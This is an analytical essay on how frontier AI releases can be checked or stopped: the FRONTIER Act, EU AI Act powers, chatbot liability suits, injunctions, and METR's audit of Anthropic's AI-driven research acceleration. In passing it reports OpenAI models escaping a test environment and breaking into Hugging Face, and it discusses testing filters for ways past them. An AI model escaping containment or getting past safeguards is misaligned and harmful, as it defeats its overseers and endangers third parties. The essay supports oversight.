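Trump has since created a "Super Intelligence Force", which is supposed to coordinate federal work on AI and engage with consumers and public interest groups, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. This may give critics somewhere to send comments, but developers still do not need a licence that critics could oppose.

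### The European Commission's power

The EU does not license general-purpose models before release either, but Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission intervene when it considers this necessary and appropriate. The Commission can tell a developer to comply with the Act, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or to reduce a systemic risk if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

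Before it demands any of this, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding. These commitments would then be much like permit conditions. Article 93 gives outside critics no role in this negotiation, but they could try to influence it indirectly by persuading the EU's scientific panel to raise an alert.

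### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in the U.S. Congress for stopping a dangerous model is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to do one of several listed things, such as help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

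The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The secretary would normally first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step in an emergency. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence for the order. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days.

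To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary would need to issue a final order with a written finding and its factual basis. That order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The developer could challenge a final order in federal court, but would have to obey it in the meantime unless the court suspended it. Each day of disobedience could cost the developer up to $10 million.

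Some supporters of stricter oversight think this power would come too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI and welcomed the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Sexton points out that the bill never requires anyone to judge whether a model should be blocked before it reaches the public. Officials may be able to act earlier than the wording suggests, though. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so an official could argue that a foreseeable risk is already present. A court would probably have to settle what the phrase means.

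Outsiders could supply evidence for an order but could not compel one. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private verifier to assess their handling of catastrophic risk at least every six months. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to inform the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary would then have to consider an order but could decline to issue one.

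Members of the public could report serious incidents confidentially. Officials would have to review every incident report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public. State attorneys general who joined the scheme could sue developers that broke the bill's rules on transparency and verification. The emergency procedure gives only the developer a right to a hearing and provides no way for anyone else to request an order or contest a decision not to issue one.

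The requirement to publish final orders, even with redactions, would let critics see the government's reasons. The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Commerce issued a directive like the one in June for that reason without following the procedure, a developer could ask a court to set it aside.

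The bill has not advanced far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in areas such as safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. Trahan's version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

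### Proposals for vetting before release

Sexton proposes something closer to a licence, in which an independent evaluator would decide before launch whether a frontier model was safe to release. A model that failed could not go on sale. The evaluator could be CAISI, the federal body that now tests models by agreement, or a licensed private verifier. Its decisions would be temporary and reversible where possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first.

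Sexton warns that a government agency acting as evaluator could be slow and that the White House might interfere with its decisions. Private verifiers might be more independent of politicians, but they could become rubber stamps because the developers would pay them. Under either arrangement, Sexton wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

OpenAI's June 2026 plan would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, but CAISI could not block them, and a developer could release a model if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the requirement would therefore be limited by CAISI's capacity to complete evaluations on time. If three companies submitted models at once and CAISI had enough staff to test only one, the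 other two companies could release theirs without a completed evaluation. By contrast, a nuclear reactor stays switched off until its licensing is complete, even if the process runs late.

Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days later. It would resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, and the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed the tests.

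| Power or proposal | Who could stop a release | Evidence | Time limit | Outsiders' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14,409 | Nobody | Voluntary tests | Up to 30 days of access | No approval to contest |
| June 2026 directive | Commerce Department | A demonstrated way round the safeguards | None announced; lifted within three weeks | One company's tip to officials |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Whatever makes action "necessary and appropriate" | None | Scientific panel's alerts |
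| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Verifiers' referrals and public incident reports |
| Third Way's proposal | CAISI or a licensed verifier | Full evaluation before launch | Temporary, but of no stated length | Could read published evaluations |
| OpenAI's plan | Nobody | CAISI's evaluation | Developer may release after the deadline | Yearly audits by firms the developer hires |

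None of these would give an outside critic the rights of an intervenor in a nuclear licensing case. In the dispute over vetted users, suppose the developer assumes in its safety case that hackers will give up after ten failed attempts to get past its filters, but the evaluator's tests show that the filters usually fail by the fortieth attempt. Under rules like the NRC's, the evaluator could submit this as a contention, the developer would have to answer it, and a board could make vetted access a condition of the licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator could send the same results to the developer's verifier or the Commerce Department, but neither would have to reply.

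## Liability for unsafe designs and court orders

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for damages without waiting for an official to act. A developer that loses usually has to pay compensation but may keep its design. If a developer expects to pay for enough injuries, a safer design is cheaper overall, so the developer has a reason to adopt one before anybody sues.

### How courts judge a design

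The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks and not using it made the product "not reasonably safe". The injured person normally must prove that such an alternative existed. The alternative must also be safer overall, so a change that would have prevented one injury but caused others just as serious does not count.

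Suppose a chatbot answers questions about how much of a medicine to take and is occasionally wrong. Its developer could check each dose against a pharmacists' database before the chatbot replies. These invented figures cover one year:

| Input | Figure | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about doses | 10 million | The developer |
| Serious injuries from wrong answers | 20 | Nobody exactly: the developer has the chat logs, and victims know only their own injuries |
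| Average harm per injury | $400,000 | Victims, doctors and courts can estimate it |
| Injuries the check would prevent | 15 | The developer, if it has tested the check |
| Cost of the check, including lost customers | $3 million | The developer |

The check would cost $3 million and prevent $6 million of harm, so a court would probably find the design defective without it. If the check prevented only five injuries, it would prevent $2 million of harm and the victim would probably lose. A victim cannot tell from the outside which is true. US lawsuits help through discovery, a stage before trial when each side has to hand over relevant evidence, but a victim needs a plausible claim to get that far.

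On the same figures, if every victim won full compensation, the check would save the developer $6 million in damages, more than it costs to add. If only one victim in four won, it would save $1.5 million, less than it costs. Liability's influence on the developer therefore depends heavily on how many victims find out what caused their injury, can afford to sue and can prove their case.

The two best-known chatbot lawsuits began in Florida and California, where victims do not always have to prove that a safer design was possible. In both states, they can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In California, they can also show that the design caused the injury, and the company, which has most of the data, must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

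### The chatbot lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent on Character.AI's app, which lets users talk to invented characters. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, the app's most prominent feature was that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a person, and the company had advertised "AI that feels alive". Garcia also complained in the suit that the app did not check users' ages. Age checks and less human-like characters were therefore fairly obvious alternatives.

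Character.AI argued that product liability law did not apply because its chatbot was software and not a tangible good (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

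Under that distinction, critics can challenge a missing age check more easily than something a chatbot wrote. The distinction may be hard to apply, because a chatbot's words result partly from how the company designed it. Conway also had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so her ruling was not a finding that the app was defective. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope, though he also thinks such suits could destroy the AI industry.

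The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). No jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling that the app was a product.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in 2025, sued over ChatGPT's design. They pointed out that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A company can hardly call an alternative design infeasible when it already uses the technology elsewhere. But OpenAI could argue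 that abruptly cutting off a suicidal user might also be dangerous.

OpenAI mainly argued that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death, and said that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). His parents must prove both that the design was defective and that the defect contributed to his death.

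In February 2026 a California judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others and halted them until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam Raine's father opposed it. The plaintiffs who requested the grouping object to features of ChatGPT including its memory for personal details, its human-like manner and its tendency to agree with users. No known ruling in these cases has decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

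Other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT users did to other people. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself to continue. The judge decided only that the suit need not wait for a similar case in state court. Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI asked another federal court to dismiss suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University.

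Victims of a mass shooting in Canada have also sued OpenAI. The company argued that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Rulings in the shooting cases could show how far a developer must go to protect other people from its users, which also matters for more destructive kinds of misuse.

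The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October rely mainly on consumer law. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. An official who can prove that a safety claim was false may not have to propose a better chatbot design. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is unusual because it concerns what a developer does before a release.

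### What the companies changed

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including ChatGPT's content blocking and users' access to emergency services. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, one of the measures the parents had asked the court to order. That November, while Garcia's case was still under way, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

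All these changes followed lawsuits, but no public evidence shows that the lawsuits caused them. OpenAI almost certainly didn't work out its plans in the few hours after the Raines filed their complaint, though it may have expected the suit. Character.AI said it was acting after news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had recently begun an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California had passed a law on them. The lawsuits probably added to this pressure, since they produced much of the news coverage, but there is no good way to separate their effect from that of the other influences.

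Internal documents explaining the companies' decisions would be much better evidence. A settlement that required a design change would answer the question for that change, but the terms of the Character.AI settlement are secret. ABC 17 News reported that the company and the plaintiffs' lawyers later promised in a joint statement to keep working together on young people's safety. Outsiders cannot tell whether the settlement requires anything more specific.

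### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals more directly with victims' lack of information. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless or that a better design was available. Liability depends on whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

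Under Article 9, victims who present enough evidence to make their claim plausible can ask a court to order the company to disclose more evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. In the medicines example, a victim could use these rules to obtain the relevant chat logs and any tests of the database check.

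A court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. These presumptions could matter a great deal for AI, because even a developer often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. A business in Hugging Face's position could not use it after a cyberattack. Developers can generally escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit this defence. The directive provides for compensation but does not give courts the power to halt a release.

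### Liability for a catastrophe

Damages are a weak deterrent when a company could not pay for the harm it risks. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $1 billion. A developer worth $500 billion could lose no more than that, so its expected liability is at most $50 million. If it considered only its own losses, it would not spend $100 million on a safeguard that eliminated the risk.

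In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe too large to pay for. If the release in this example also had a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident, and that accident happened, a court could award $95 billion in punitive damages to make up the missing $950 million of expected liability. The developer would then have a financial reason to pay for the safeguard.

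Such an award would be 9,500 times the compensation. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court considered the harm the defendant's conduct might have caused. But a jury would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Legislators could avoid some of these problems by writing the rule into a statute, though the constitutional limit would remain.

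Weil also favours strict liability, under which a developer must pay for harm its system causes, however careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the design test, a developer that added every reasonable safeguard would owe nothing for the injuries that remained, even if nobody yet knew how to make the system safe. Strict liability would make the developer consider whether to release the system at all. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer would have to examine the risk and money would be available for victims.

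Ball (2025) makes the opposing case in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that liability is useful when people and businesses put AI to use, but he opposes holding frontier developers liable when customers misuse their models. He compares AI to electricity and telephones. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because a telephone's possible uses are too varied for the company to answer for all of them. Intelligence is even more general, so almost any misuse of it is arguably foreseeable.

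Ball also expects practical problems. Plaintiffs would sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, would almost always lose, because a closed model can always have stronger safeguards. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards, and one bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and others unable to afford or even get insurance. Victims also receive only about half the compensation awarded, and most of the rest goes to legal and administrative costs.

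An AI developer, unlike a power company, can often inspect its customers' requests and refuse dangerous ones, which weakens the comparison with electricity. Ball lists monitoring for illicit use among the safeguards a governance system should encourage. He also acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are heavily regulated, but frontier AI in the United States is not. Removing liability without replacing it would therefore remove one of the few reasons developers now have to be cautious. Ball's own plan would protect only developers certified by approved private bodies.

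Strict liability would partly answer his worry about juries, since they would not have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, but they would still have to decide what caused the harm. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), objects that strict liability assumes courts can weigh all its consequences. He thinks it could keep very beneficial systems off the market, because their victims are visible and the people they help are not. Ball's history of insurance also raises a problem for Weil, since compulsory insurance would amount to a ban if no insurer offered it.

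The two sides disagree much less about accidents inside a company. Ball wrote that OpenAI "could and likely should face tort liability" if a model escaped a test environment and began defrauding people. A year later, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. His argument against liability for misuse would not apply to claims over such an incident.

### Court orders before the harm

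A critic who wants to prevent an injury needs an injunction. Courts can act very quickly when the danger is specific, as a case from April 2026 shows. A woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. Her *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked a San Francisco court to order OpenAI to keep him off all its products and ensure that he had not opened new accounts.

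Four days after she sued, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had already suspended the account the day before she sued. The order therefore placed little extra burden on the company and mainly stopped it from restoring the account. An employee had allegedly restored it once before, a day after an automated system shut it down.

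OpenAI mentioned that even this narrow order might affect the man's constitutional right to free speech, but the judge apparently did not discuss the point, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A developer would probably press such an argument much harder against an order that kept a chatbot from millions of people.

A preliminary injunction is a court order that applies until the court decides the case. To get one in federal court, a party must pass the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). They must show that they will probably win the case and will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order. A possibility of such harm is not enough. They must also show that the balance of hardships favours them and that an injunction is in the public interest.

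In *Winter*, environmental groups sought to protect whales from naval sonar. Lower courts ordered the Navy to take precautions during training off California, such as switching off the sonar when a marine mammal came near. The Navy argued that 40 years of training there had caused no documented injury to a marine mammal. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged, holding that the public interest in realistic training outweighed even a proven risk of irreparable harm. AI developers could make a similar argument about national security.

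The requirement of probable harm would be hard to meet before a release. Suppose the model in the earlier dispute, which is good at breaking into computer networks, would lead to attacks on 100 of the 10,000 organisations at risk. Serious harm to somebody would be almost certain, but a hospital that sued would have only about a 1% chance of being among the victims. The kind of test results that could give the hospital standing would also help it show probable harm, and evidence that someone planned to attack it would help even more.

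The hospital would also need to show that the release probably broke the law, which is difficult under ordinary injury law when nobody has been injured. If it won the injunction, the judge could make it post security to cover the developer's losses in case the order later proved wrong. Those losses could be enormous for a popular model, though judges have some discretion over the amount of security. The hospital might do better in a state court with a more flexible test, such as California's, where judges weigh the strength of the case against the harm each side would suffer while the case is pending.

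Courts can also block restrictions that officials impose. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. Perez describes how a federal court blocked the moratorium because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then replaced the moratorium with another that had the same effect, and an appeals court later held that this was not contempt. A developer might likewise challenge an order that restricted every frontier model because one had caused an accident.

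A company ordered to change a design may not carry out the order as the judge intended. A federal court ordered Apple to let app developers link to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the resulting purchases and showed users a warning screen, which the judge found was designed to deter them. The judge held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating only the spirit of an order. An AI developer told to "add effective filters" would have similar freedom in how it complied, so a critic would do better to ask for a measurable result, such as a maximum failure rate on a specified test.

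### Orders to delete a model

A model can keep a harmful ability even after its developer is ordered to stop using the data that produced it. Everalbum, a photo storage company, used customers' pictures without proper consent to develop face recognition. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to delete both the data and the models and algorithms it had built with them. In 2024 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a broader order over facial recognition in its shops, which required it to delete the images and the models derived from them and banned it from using such systems in its shops or online for five years.

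Perez thinks this approach is promising for AI because the danger often lies in the model itself. But people can quickly copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. An inspector who finds the original gone cannot be sure there are no other copies. Both companies had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A false statement would be perjury, which is a real deterrent, but somebody would first have to discover that it was false.

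Compliance with the Rite Aid order's ban on use is easier to check, at least in shops, because staff and customers may notice the cameras. A frontier developer that secretly kept a model for internal research would be much harder to catch. Perez points out that an agency can build the means to check compliance through continuing supervision, whereas a court that issues a single order may lack the access and expertise.

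## Access, audits and the right to publish

Most outside critics have to rely on what a developer publishes or what a court makes it disclose. An assessor that the developer agrees to give access can see far more, but cannot stop a release. Its findings can still affect a deployment decision if the developer acts on them, or if they reach an official, investor or customer whom the developer has to take seriously. Whether either happens depends heavily on the assessor's contract with the developer.

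### What the contract decides

Suppose the developer in the dispute over vetted users gives the evaluator five days with the model and leaves all the filters on. The evaluator can look for ways past the filters, but it cannot measure how dangerous the model would be without them, and the company doesn't have to disclose that its own staff have already found a way past. If the evaluator finds one too, the contract might let it publish its recommendation but not the failure rate. Readers would then have to decide whether to believe the evaluator or the company without seeing that figure.

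*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and time, and defines three levels. At the lowest level, assessors can send the model requests and read its answers, but they learn little else. At the middle level, they get a partial view of its internal workings and substantial information about it. At the highest, they get full access to the internals and comprehensive information. The main benefit of deeper access is fewer false negatives, in which an assessor misses a dangerous ability the model has.

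In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits that would cover the whole company as well as its models. Auditors would examine internal use, security and how the company makes safety decisions, none of which a test of the finished product can reveal. The proposal has four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems at the first level to continuous verification at the fourth, which should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They want the first level to be the baseline for frontier AI, and the most advanced developers to reach the second soon. Even a fourth-level audit would only produce better evidence, and somebody else would still have to act on it.

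### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the most thorough outside assessment of a frontier developer so far at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, to find out how much the company's own AI was speeding up its research. If each model helps build the next one sooner, the company has less time to check a model before relying on it. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI builds its own successors, recursive self-improvement.

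Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, said the company began the assessment with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He described the assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September.

The table lists the main terms, drawn largely from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and a summary by the small news site Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

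| Contract term | What it settles | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which questions the assessor may pursue | Whether progress had accelerated, and why. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety |
| Access | What the assessor may see | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models |
| Time | How long the work lasts, and how close to a release it ends | Eleven weeks, not tied to a release |
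| Payment | Who funds the work | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's AI for the analysis |
| Editorial control | Who decides the conclusions | METR |
| Redaction | What the company may remove | Any non-public information |
| Exclusivity | Whether the assessor may also work with rivals | No known restriction |

METR saw more than it had expected, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, and surveys of employees. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and sometimes did, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. The assessment therefore depended on records that Anthropic chose to keep and share, and it would fall well short of the deception-proof audit that Brundage and colleagues imagine.

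### The estimate and its uncertainty

Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the company's models had gained points at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

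METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offered two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. From the public evidence alone, a reader could reasonably believe that progress had sped up without being confident that its pace had doubled.

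METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate doubled, this means it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. It was much less sure about the rest, and thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

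In informal Slack polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight. Someone who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

### A threshold that the company judges for itself

These numbers matter for deployment decisions because Anthropic has tied safeguards to one of them. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

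Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the document, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

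These estimates are too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the true figure was as likely to be above 1.97 as below it, the chance that Anthropic had already reached the threshold was just under half. The public could not have guessed this from a statement that the company was below 2. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further after reading her colleagues' work, saying it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

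A defender of Anthropic's position could reply that the threshold concerns only the speed-up that AI causes, so if other factors account for a fifth of the acceleration, a doubling overall would not quite be a doubling due to AI. This is fair, but it makes the safeguards depend on the 80% estimate, one of the least certain numbers in the assessment. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold, so METR's opinion does not bind it.

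METR also published this finding late, on 5 November, almost four months after the date it was assessing. If Anthropic was working at twice its old speed, it would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training runs finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. By the time the public learned that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, Anthropic had probably trained two more.

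### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table describing the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

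McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That would increase the danger METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said it was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

The argument about a roadmap is serious, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its speed would be very useful to its competitors. But outsiders cannot check whether each redaction was made to protect such information, and the same contract would have let Anthropic remove a fact because it was embarrassing. thezvi endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to rivals. A second evaluator with the same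 access could also check METR's reasoning in private.

Redaction had been much less of a problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The autumn work at Anthropic went deeper into how the company builds its models, which is what it most wants to keep from competitors. More access may therefore improve an assessor's conclusions but reduce the evidence it can publish.

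METR also disclosed pressures on its own independence. Anthropic had offered one team member a job, which they declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it still mildly criticised them.

### What Anthropic did afterwards

This case is a useful test of whether publication changes what a developer does, because METR had published criticism of Anthropic before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the problem was a staff survey with too few participants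 and imprecise questions.

For that review, Anthropic shared the list of survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results of its own monitoring, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Three months after the May criticism, METR began its eleven weeks of work with far more data. The criticism may have helped METR get that access, but McCandlish gave a different reason for it. In METR's view, Anthropic's next public report, in August, still understated the acceleration, so on this evidence the criticism did not make the company's public claims accurate.

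McCandlish agreed with many of the November findings and responded mainly by promising that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, explain where it stood in relation to its safety framework, and announce new steps on safety and security. By 24 November Anthropic was warning that it was very close to AI that can build itself, according to a TechCrunch headline cited in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). This public message was much more alarming than the one in August.

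Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published a second essay on slowing the pace of AI. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei listed five elements that any effective AI law should contain at a minimum, and opposed a broad federal override of state laws. But he had been calling for a slower pace since 12 September, when METR was still collecting data, so the essay is weak evidence of METR's influence.

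No known public statement links a delayed, narrowed or cancelled Anthropic release to METR's findings. A month is a short time to judge by, and Anthropic might make such a decision without announcing it. The company also had an unusual reason to take METR's findings seriously, because it planned to sell shares to the public in late November and investors would be reading about it closely. Even so, METR seems to have influenced what Anthropic told the public more than what it did with its models.

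### Negotiating the right to publish

Amodei promised in September that embedded evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But in contract talks as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

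Anthropic disputed part of this account. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

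The distinction between old and new evaluators matters because Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business whose owner, Accenture, also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, an evaluator whose parent gains from Anthropic's success will need Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. The details of Faculty's access and reporting were still undecided then.

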